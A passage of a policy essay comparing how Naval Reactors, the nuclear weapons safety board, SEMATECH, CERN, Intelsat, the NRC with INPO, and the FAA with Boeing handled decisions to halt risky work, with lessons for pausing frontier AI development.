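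Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. President Reagan set its structure by executive order, which Congress later made law. The director serves for eight years, far longer than most officials, and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The same office is responsible for designing, building, operating, repairing and disposing of every reactor. A director who saves money on a design will therefore probably still be in charge if the design causes trouble.

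The director's headquarters has its own engineers, who can check contractors' calculations. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to the director rather than through local managers. Examiners regularly test each ship's crew, and the director personally interviews officers applying to the programme. The board that investigated the Columbia accident studied Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It noted that managers encourage minority opinions and, when nobody disagrees, consider it their job to look for objections. Robert Lund of Morton Thiokol faced the opposite expectation on the night before Challenger's launch.

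Naval Reactors largely regulates itself because outside checks are weak. Civilian regulators have reviewed new naval reactor designs as advisers but do not license them, and the law excludes the programme from the safety board's jurisdiction. Congress and its auditors can investigate, and environmental laws apply to the programme's sites. The programme's director is responsible for both safety and schedule, a combination that failed at NASA.

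Several features may make up for this. The Navy's crews live a few metres from the reactors, a serious accident could close foreign ports to its nuclear ships, and the reactors are all variations on one well-understood design. Frontier AI developers have neither a stable design nor users who live next to the machinery. Internal discipline can also lapse. In 2014 the Navy found that instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina had been sharing answers to a qualification exam, and it expelled more than 30 sailors. It learned of the cheating from a sailor who had been offered the answers.

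### New rules and a shrinking board, 2025–26

The weapons laboratories have never had Naval Reactors' continuity of leadership, so the outside adviser matters more there. The safety board needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers's term ended in October, leaving only Patricia Lee, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 had stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms. After a year without a quorum, the board could offer only non-binding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review, and that year ended in early 2026. The Secretary must respond publicly to a formal recommendation but can ignore advice.

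GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that quarrels among members had earlier damaged the board's effectiveness, but that it had since fixed most of the faults reviewers identified.

The department also began to withhold information. DNFSB (2025) reported to Congress in July that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. NNSA excluded the board's staff from a regular call on which NNSA sites share safety lessons. It blacked out parts of reports from the Nevada site, where it conducts underground experiments with nuclear material. It refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The board said it had been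 unable to review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives there from stray current.

NNSA justified this by saying that some documents were internal or recorded decisions not yet made, and that others covered facilities outside the board's remit. But the law requires the Secretary to give the board prompt and unfettered access to whatever it considers necessary. A 2018 order was meant to restrict that access, and Congress responded by limiting the Secretary's power to refuse, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. The board can now report a refusal to Congress, but it still cannot compel the department to comply.

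Federal supervision inside the department can also lapse. During the government shutdown of fiscal year 2026, NNSA sent most of its federal staff home while its contractors continued nuclear operations, as DNFSB (2026) noted in a letter to the Energy Secretary. The board, meanwhile, continued its inspections.

Meanwhile, the Department of Energy was reviewing about 80 internal orders to speed up weapons work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). Project Velocity was later renamed the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. On 13 August 2026 the department released the first results, which cover all its national laboratories, including those that will work on its AI programme. About 58 directives were revised or cancelled, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative*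 (2026). In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department says the changes respond to three decades of independent reviews that criticised the directives as needlessly complex, and promises to keep strong protections for workers and the public.

That complaint has some basis. GAO heard in 2005 that scientists at Los Alamos saw excessive safety rules as an obstacle to their work, though it treated this as a sign of a poor safety culture. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the new directives. Among other objections, they write that the changes eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right, a future director would lack figures like those Nanos cited in 2004, and outsiders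 could not use them to check whether a stop was justified.

The department had already cut about 750 pages, roughly two-thirds, from its rules for experimental civilian reactors. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that officials shared the new versions with ten companies before the public knew they existed. President Trump had ordered at least three such reactors to start up by 4 July 2026. Idaho National Laboratory's *Modernizing Regulation for Advanced Nuclear Energy* says the changes remove unnecessary steps without lowering standards.

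The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) compares this period to the Cold War, when the government shielded the sites from outside scrutiny to maximise production. The association campaigns against nuclear weapons, and its comparison goes too far in one respect, because the board's complaints are public and people living near Hanford in 1949 had no similar source of information. In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at PF-4. The board counted it as the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that most of the facility's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. The board has less information about the Nevada site, where the department has denied it unredacted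 reports, operational databases and the schedules of highly hazardous work, as *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November.

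## SEMATECH and other research consortia

A cautious member of a consortium might insist on a review that a single owner, such as the Energy Department at the weapons laboratories, could skip. How much this helps depends on what the members control jointly. The American chipmakers who formed SEMATECH shared some research but kept control of their own factories, while the European states that fund CERN share its machines.

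### How SEMATECH divided control

In the early 1980s Japanese companies were taking the world market for computer chips from American ones. In August 1987 a group of US chipmakers, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", to improve American production methods. Most accounts give 14 founders, though *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) counts 13 in 1987 and a fourteenth in 1988. The Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips, and in December 1987 Congress authorised it to take part. According to GAO, Congress appropriated $100 million for each of the first two fiscal years, and the members had to pay at least half of a yearly budget of about $200 million.

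The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had made such a venture less risky. Antitrust law lets parties harmed by collusion among competitors sue for three times their losses. For joint research, the act required courts to weigh the benefits against the harm, and it limited what registered ventures could be made to pay to actual losses. But its protection did not cover agreements that restricted members' other research, except where a venture needed them to protect confidential information. SEMATECH could not have kept that protection if it had ordered Intel to stop one of its own projects. An agreement among AI companies to pause would face the same difficulty. In 2026, chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust suit against four AI companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

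According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. About 220 of the 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. They tested manufacturing equipment and worked on etching finer circuits, then took what they learned back to their employers. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and it did not limit members' own research. Members could leave on two years' notice.

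SEMATECH's member companies set its agenda. The law governing SEMATECH, in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), capped public money at half of its research costs and required it to develop an annual plan in consultation with the Defense Secretary and an advisory council. An independent auditor checked the spending. But Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* from the think tank CSIS. Large members reputedly had more say than small ones, and some small chipmakers stayed out because they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

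SEMATECH soon gave up its original plan to build a model factory and moved money to the companies that make chip-making equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported. Spending on projects with those companies rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. Three members that disliked the new direction left in 1992 and 1993. They could not make SEMATECH change course, but they lost little by leaving because each still had its own laboratories.

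### What members did with their own research

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 American semiconductor firms, six of them SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership reduced research spending by roughly 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million a year across the members in the sample. They concluded that members had mainly used SEMATECH to avoid duplicating each other's work, rather than to pay for research that no single firm would fund.

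Their formula also suggests that SEMATECH replaced little of its members' own research. Suppose that 14 members of equal size each pay 1% of sales and the government matches every dollar. Each member then has access to research worth 28% of its sales. If a dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, the member's total spending, including its dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales makes θ about 0.09, so each dollar of joint research replaced about nine cents of research at each company. The six members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, nearly ten times SEMATECH's budget.

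Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's original data and could not reproduce many of their results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of figures, misplaced the decimal point in one estimate, and counted a dozen companies that did not make or design chips. With corrections and more data, Flamm and Wang still found that members probably spent somewhat less on research, but with large margins of error. They also argued that joint research can encourage firms to do more of their own, a possibility that the nine-cent calculation rules out by assumption.

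It is even harder to establish whether SEMATECH revived the American industry. US chipmakers did recover, and Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million for annual payments of about $17 million. But over the same period the dollar fell sharply, a trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. GAO (1992) reported that the loss of market share had stopped, but that SEMATECH's part in this was unclear. SEMATECH also put $75 million into GCA, an equipment maker that failed anyway. Flamm and Wang think the only certain evidence is that members kept paying after federal money ended in fiscal 1996.

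A joint programme of AI safety research might lead companies to cut their own safety work. That would save money if the shared work were just as good, but fewer teams would check for mistakes.

### Solvents and miscarriages

Chip factories use toxic gases and solvents, and many of the production workers were women. In 1986, a health study paid for by Digital Equipment, a founding member of SEMATECH, found miscarriages at twice the expected rate at one of the company's plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association then funded a much larger study at the University of California, Davis. It took three years, cost $3.8 million and covered 15,000 workers at 14 company sites, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*. Women who worked in the rooms where chips are made had about 40% more miscarriages than other women at the same companies.

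The evidence for that figure was mixed. Among past pregnancies, the increase was 43%, with a margin of error from a 5% decrease to more than a doubling. Among women followed forward in time, it was 25%, with a margin that extended further below zero. Either result alone could have been due to chance. The stronger evidence was that risk rose with exposure to particular solvents, chiefly ethylene-based glycol ethers, which were already known to be toxic. In the second group, all four pregnancies among women who worked with these ethers ended in miscarriage. Schenker (1995), who led the study, argued that the agreement between its separate parts greatly strengthened the case that the work caused the miscarriages.

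Meanwhile the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, was pressing SEMATECH to research cleaner production. SEMATECH had already found ways to reuse acid and to replace arsine, a poisonous gas, with solid arsenic. But *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1992, reported that SEMATECH had not answered a request for a list of the dangerous substances it used, had then broken off contact after a local organiser criticised it in the press, and two months later had said it was open to dialogue.

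The campaigners admitted that they had little influence in Congress, but SEMATECH's federal money was due for renewal that year and one member company had just announced that it was leaving. They asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal with its own budget line. Congress earmarked part of the grant for cleaner manufacturing. Campaigners have put the sum at $10 million, about a tenth of a year's grant.

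SEMATECH's suppliers' association later helped organise a workshop on preventing pollution, and SEMATECH itself put $750,000 into a university research centre for cleaner chip-making, which the National Science Foundation also backed (NSF, 1996). By then most chipmakers had voluntarily stopped using the suspect glycol ethers. The federal workplace safety regulator proposed strict limits on these solvents in 1993 but never adopted them.

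SEMATECH could not have given such an order. The law that funded it contains no rules for members' factories, and its own rules governed only joint work. A member that disliked an instruction could have refused it and, after two years, stopped paying. Congress had more influence because it supplied half the budget, but the most it could do was threaten to withdraw $100 million a year, which paid for research in Austin. An AI consortium with the same structure could fund better tests for dangerous models, but each company would still decide whether to run them and what to do about the results.

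### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN has the central control that SEMATECH lacked. Its member states pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing Council. CERN owns its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Before the collider started in 2008, critics feared that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

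CERN commissioned two safety reviews. In 2003 a group of six physicists, most of whom worked elsewhere, found no danger. In 2008 a second group, with four CERN theorists and one member from a Russian institute, updated the work. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists who advise the Council, endorsed the second report.

The main argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the collider can produce. The 2008 group estimated that these collisions already amounted to about a million collider programmes, and the Earth has survived them. This argument did not depend on any theory of black holes.

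Critics replied that the comparison was imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at close to the speed of light, while one made in a head-on collision might move slowly enough for gravity to trap it. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, and Steven Giddings responded by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars. Cosmic rays also hit these stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, yet astronomers see many that have survived for billions of years.

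Two men sued in federal court in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the American contribution to CERN's Large Hadron Collider until it had been reviewed further. The judge dismissed the case, finding that $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, did not give the United States enough control to make the collider a major federal project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the feared harm was speculative. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to block the collider's start, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint. None of these courts held a trial on the physics. CERN, like many international organisations, has immunity from national courts.

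The reviewers were physicists chosen by CERN who wanted the machine to run. The Manhattan Project scientists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air were also chosen by their project and wanted it to succeed. But CERN published its argument, so hostile experts could look for mistakes, and its most important evidence was the continued existence of stars that anyone with a telescope could observe. Outsiders' ability to check a review matters more than who employs the reviewers, and a review by a project's own scientists is much weaker evidence without it.

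Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford used the collider to show why it matters that even a published argument can be wrong. Suppose a review puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such review in a thousand contains a fatal error, and the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand if this review has such an error. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. These numbers are invented, but whenever a stated risk is tiny, most of the real risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. An AI company's safety case has a further weakness, because nothing has tested similar models for billions of years, as cosmic rays have tested collisions like the collider's.

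CERN did halt the collider soon after it started, but for a different reason. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a leak of several tonnes of helium. Repairs took 14 months. Engineers then ran the machine at about half its design energy until 2013, when they shut it down to strengthen the connections. CERN accepted this slower start even though it was competing with an American collider to be first to find a particle called the Higgs boson. However, CERN was protecting its own equipment and would have paid for another failure itself.

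### Intelsat and the shared veto

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had a mix of commercial and strategic aims closer to those of AI. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose it as a model for an international AGI project. The United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other firms to build the technology.

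Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute that share, but it could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

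If those rules governed a launch that some members considered unsafe, the results would be:

| Proposal | United States | Canada, Australia and Japan | European members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a launch | For | For | Against | Approved after 60 days |
| Approve a launch | For | Against | Against | Blocked |
| Suspend launches already approved | Against | For | For | Rejected |

The effect of a shared veto therefore depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If each new step needs approval, a worried minority can stop the work by withholding its votes. But if work continues until members vote to stop it, the member with the most to gain can use its veto to keep the work going. An AI consortium that wanted cautious members to have real influence would have to require a fresh vote before each large training run and each release. It would also need to avoid a rule like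 Intelsat's 60-day limit, which was meant to prevent deadlock but would let a safety objection delay the work by only two months.

Such a veto has drawbacks. A member could block work for commercial advantage and call it caution, and a project that often deadlocked would lose members to faster rivals. Intelsat's founders agreed on the interim rules in two years because there were few of them and they postponed the hardest questions. Replacing those rules took four years, from the start of talks in 1969 until the new agreements took effect in 1973. The new agreements capped the American share at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, though armed forces already had their own.

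MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international AGI project would be desirable. Intelsat is weak evidence about safety, because its members argued over money, prestige and influence rather than catastrophic risk, but it does show that founders can steer a technology early. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, planned satellites in medium orbits that would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted worldwide coverage and pushed Intelsat towards satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which worked with cheaper ground stations. It could do this because the network did not yet exist, whereas an AI consortium formed now would have to redirect companies that already sell their models to the public.

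### What members keep for themselves

| | SEMATECH's research | Members' chip factories | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Worker and environmental groups | Workers, then university researchers | Outside critics |
| Who had the power to stop | Member companies; Congress could cut the money | Each company | CERN's management and Council |
| Did they answer for the schedule? | Companies did, Congress did not | Yes | Yes |
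| What happened to the work | Partly redirected | Redirected to other solvents | Unchanged by the safety reviews |
| What forced the outcome | A condition on federal money | Health studies | Reviews that found no danger |

The condition on SEMATECH's funding is the clearest case here of outsiders changing a consortium's work, and it worked because the members wanted the grant renewed. Frontier AI companies are less exposed to such pressure. A government grant of $100 million a year would add about 0.2% to OpenAI's 2026 spending on computing power. Offering computing power or access to classified data might influence the companies more. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which is the Energy Department's partnership with AI companies and others, could attach conditions to both.

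Whether members pooled their facilities would matter more than the size of the grant. CERN's Council can halt the collider because its members have no second one, while SEMATECH's members had dozens of factories. If the companies in an AI consortium kept their own data centres, they could all go on training models there after the consortium suspended the joint project. In Gan's racing model, a laboratory that slows down alone removes only a small part of the risk, and the same could be true of a consortium that paused while its members carried on. The consortium's votes would bind its members only if they had agreed to train their most capable models solely in the joint project. Antitrust law, national governments and the members' own investors would all make that agreement hard to reach.

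## Privately financed industries under public regulators: nuclear power and Boeing

Unlike SEMATECH, which could not order its members to change their factories, a regulator that issues licences can close a factory. An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell an airliner. In both industries, private managers are responsible for the schedule, and a public body can order them to stop.

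### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and nobody died.

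Two people had raised concerns before the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. The reactor was at low power, and its core was not damaged. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, wrote in February 1978 that other operators might make the same mistake and needed clear instructions, but his memos stalled inside the company. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued his own concerns about Davis-Besse for over a year before taking them to two NRC commissioners six days before the accident.

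President Carter appointed an outside commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. It found that the fault that probably started the accident had occurred at least twice before at the plant, and that the owner, Metropolitan Edison, had not corrected it. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) also described an NRC so absorbed in licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC's staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. Congress had created the NRC five years earlier to end the conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but one serving commissioner still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

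According to Time's *Energy*, Metropolitan Edison's training had met the NRC's standards, which the commission called shallow. The NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the most the law allowed. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion.

The NRC granted no full-power operating licence until August 1980, 17 months after the Three Mile Island accident, although the Kemeny Commission did not ask for a moratorium. During that time the NRC wrote new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. The emergency-planning requirements later helped to keep the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island from opening. The NRC also had other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes within weeks of the accident, but most American reactors kept running throughout.

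### How the industry inspects itself

In December 1979 the utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No law required it, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). Its board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects. It works like this:

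1. INPO writes standards with the industry's help. They often go beyond the legal requirements.
2. A team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants visits each site and watches people work. In 2006 the industry lent more than 600 people for short assignments.
3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, with an overall mark. In the 1980s the marks ran from 1, the best, to 5.
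4. Once a year INPO shows a closed meeting of chief executives the marks of every plant, by name.
5. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's president goes to its chief executive, then to its board. The last resort is suspension from membership.

The marks also affect what a company pays for insurance, because INPO shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together. Suspension would make insurance hard to obtain, but INPO reported in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that suspension had never been necessary.

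The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why companies submit to INPO's oversight in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran their plants. Rees calls this communitarian regulation. In his account, the chief executives' meeting matters because a low mark embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion counts most. INPO also recruited many of its staff, including its first president, from Admiral Rickover's naval reactor programme and adopted some of that programme's habits.

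The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. According to an INPO executive in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Six a year would cost a plant about $60 million, so much of what INPO asked for paid for itself.

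It is harder to establish how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC rewrote its own rules over the same years and every plant joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Rees himself thought that INPO drew influence from the NRC's power to punish.

Devanney, a commentator who rates INPO's inspectors well above the NRC's, attributes their effectiveness to money rather than community. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help pay for an accident at any reactor, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact". But in 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the owner stood to lose if the public turned against nuclear power. The share is now about $166 million, so the financial tie between owners is probably stronger today than when the utilities founded INPO.

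Critics also object that plant reports are confidential. INPO and its members argue that staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. The consumer group Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. People living near a badly run plant therefore could not read information about it that was known to its owner's competitors.

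Even two layers of inspection did not catch everything. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 but let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

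### Peach Bottom, 1984–89

More than two years before Peach Bottom closed, INPO knew that the Pennsylvania plant, run by Philadelphia Electric, was in trouble. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter of January 1988, which Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found declining performance and told the chief executive, James Everett. A year later they rated the plant 5. Everett's managers were so defensive that Pate wrote to him again, then met privately with him and John Austin in April 1986. Senior NRC officials also complained to the company. That autumn INPO improved the plant's rating from 5 to 4.

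In late 1986 the company assigned six engineers from General Electric to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep, told the company's managers without result, and then went to the NRC. Its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). On 31 March the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

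Before the shutdown, INPO had diagnosed a bad culture but had warned only the company. Outsiders working inside the plant and a regulator that could act within a week brought about the shutdown. INPO's influence grew once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators in its recovery plan, and INPO told a committee of the board in August 1987 that the company's underlying approach to management had not changed. The NRC rejected the company's position at a public meeting in September, and INPO again rated the plant 5. In his letter, Pate then asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

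In his covering note, Austin maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned within weeks, and a new chief executive replaced Everett that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators smaller amounts, the first fines it had imposed on individual operators. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after a two-year shutdown.

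The NRC now relies more heavily on INPO. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer inspections. But INPO membership is voluntary. Of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor. Insurers may still push them to join. The older utilities joined after an accident frightened them all, an experience that these start-ups and most AI companies have not had.

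### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and the following year American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to buy hundreds. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but decided instead to put new engines on the 737, which it could deliver years sooner and which pilots of the older model could fly with little extra training.

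The larger engines changed the way the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it wrongly. In 2016 Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as before. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed learned of this change only after the first crash. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived that group.

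The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it delegates some of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Since 2009, Boeing had selected these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Under this kind of delegation, the manufacturer does part of the regulator's review itself, although the regulator still issues the certificate.

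On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered the software. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more such crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

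China grounded the aircraft the next day, followed by Indonesia. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's aviation agency did the same. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump that day to vouch for the aircraft, and the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that showed the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States grounded the MAX that afternoon.

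The FAA knew the 737 MAX better than any other regulator but was among the last to ground it. It said it was waiting for data. China, which grounded the aircraft early, may have had other motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a rival airliner. But most of the regulators that moved first had no such dispute, and none had certified the original design, so they could ground the aircraft without admitting a mistake of their own.

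The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, and the FAA required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and barred the company from pressuring them.

### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the bolts. Investigators also blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, had urged Boeing to halt the line because exhausted workers were rushing and making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running.

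The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for almost three weeks. It then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until inspectors were satisfied with the factory. Boeing's output fell well below that limit in 2024. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). AirInsight's *737 MAX* dates the end of the cap to March 2026, but the FAA was still approving each increase after that.

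Boeing now wants to raise 737 MAX production to 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. That depends partly on a new assembly line at Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the FAA had added the 737 to Everett's production certificate, but that Boeing must still pass an audit before it can deliver aircraft from the new line or speed up production. The FAA has also kept more of the design review for itself. When it certified the smaller MAX-7 in August, after almost a decade, it stressed that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems (FAA, 2026). According to AirInsight, however, it has begun to let Boeing's employees do some of the final checks on individual aircraft again.

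Unlike a grounding, a production cap doesn't cut off airlines that already depend on the aircraft. The company can keep selling, but must show that its safety system works before it can increase production. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers, or how much computing power, a developer adds until it passes an audit. The FAA could enforce its limit easily because it counts aircraft one by one, but copies of a model are harder to count, particularly if the developer has published it.

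### Shared liability and delegated review

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Peach Bottom, 1987 | 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Door plug, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Manufacturer's engineer, NRC inspector | INPO, then contractors on shift | Boeing engineer | Factory manager, in 2018 |
| Who had the power to stop | Plant owners, NRC | Plant owner, NRC | Boeing, FAA, foreign regulators | Boeing, FAA |
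| Did they answer for the schedule? | Owners did, NRC did not | Owner did, NRC did not | Boeing did, regulators did not | Boeing did, FAA did not |
| What happened to the work | New licences delayed 17 months | Plant shut for two years | Grounded 20 months and redesigned | Fleet grounded three weeks, output capped |
| What forced the outcome | A partial meltdown | A report to the NRC | 346 deaths and foreign groundings | A failure in flight |

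Peach Bottom is the only one of the four cases in which work stopped before an accident. The plant had inspectors from other companies, who had nothing to gain from flattering it, and a regulator whose own staff could verify a report and issue an order. Boeing employed its own reviewers and has no equivalent of INPO. Its only large competitor gains customers when Boeing has problems, whereas most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

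AI companies compete as directly as Boeing and Airbus do, which suggests that peer inspection would be hard to start. Once started, it might survive, as INPO kept all its members after many states opened their electricity markets and some reactor owners began to compete. A disaster caused by one company's model could also lead governments to restrict every company's models, so the hostage logic applies at least in part.

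### Whether the fear of losing money stops firms sooner

Defenders of private control reply that a company has a better reason than any official to prevent accidents, because an accident can ruin it. The MAX grounding did cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and Muilenburg lost his job. But both Boeing and Philadelphia Electric had warnings, and neither stopped until a regulator forced it to.

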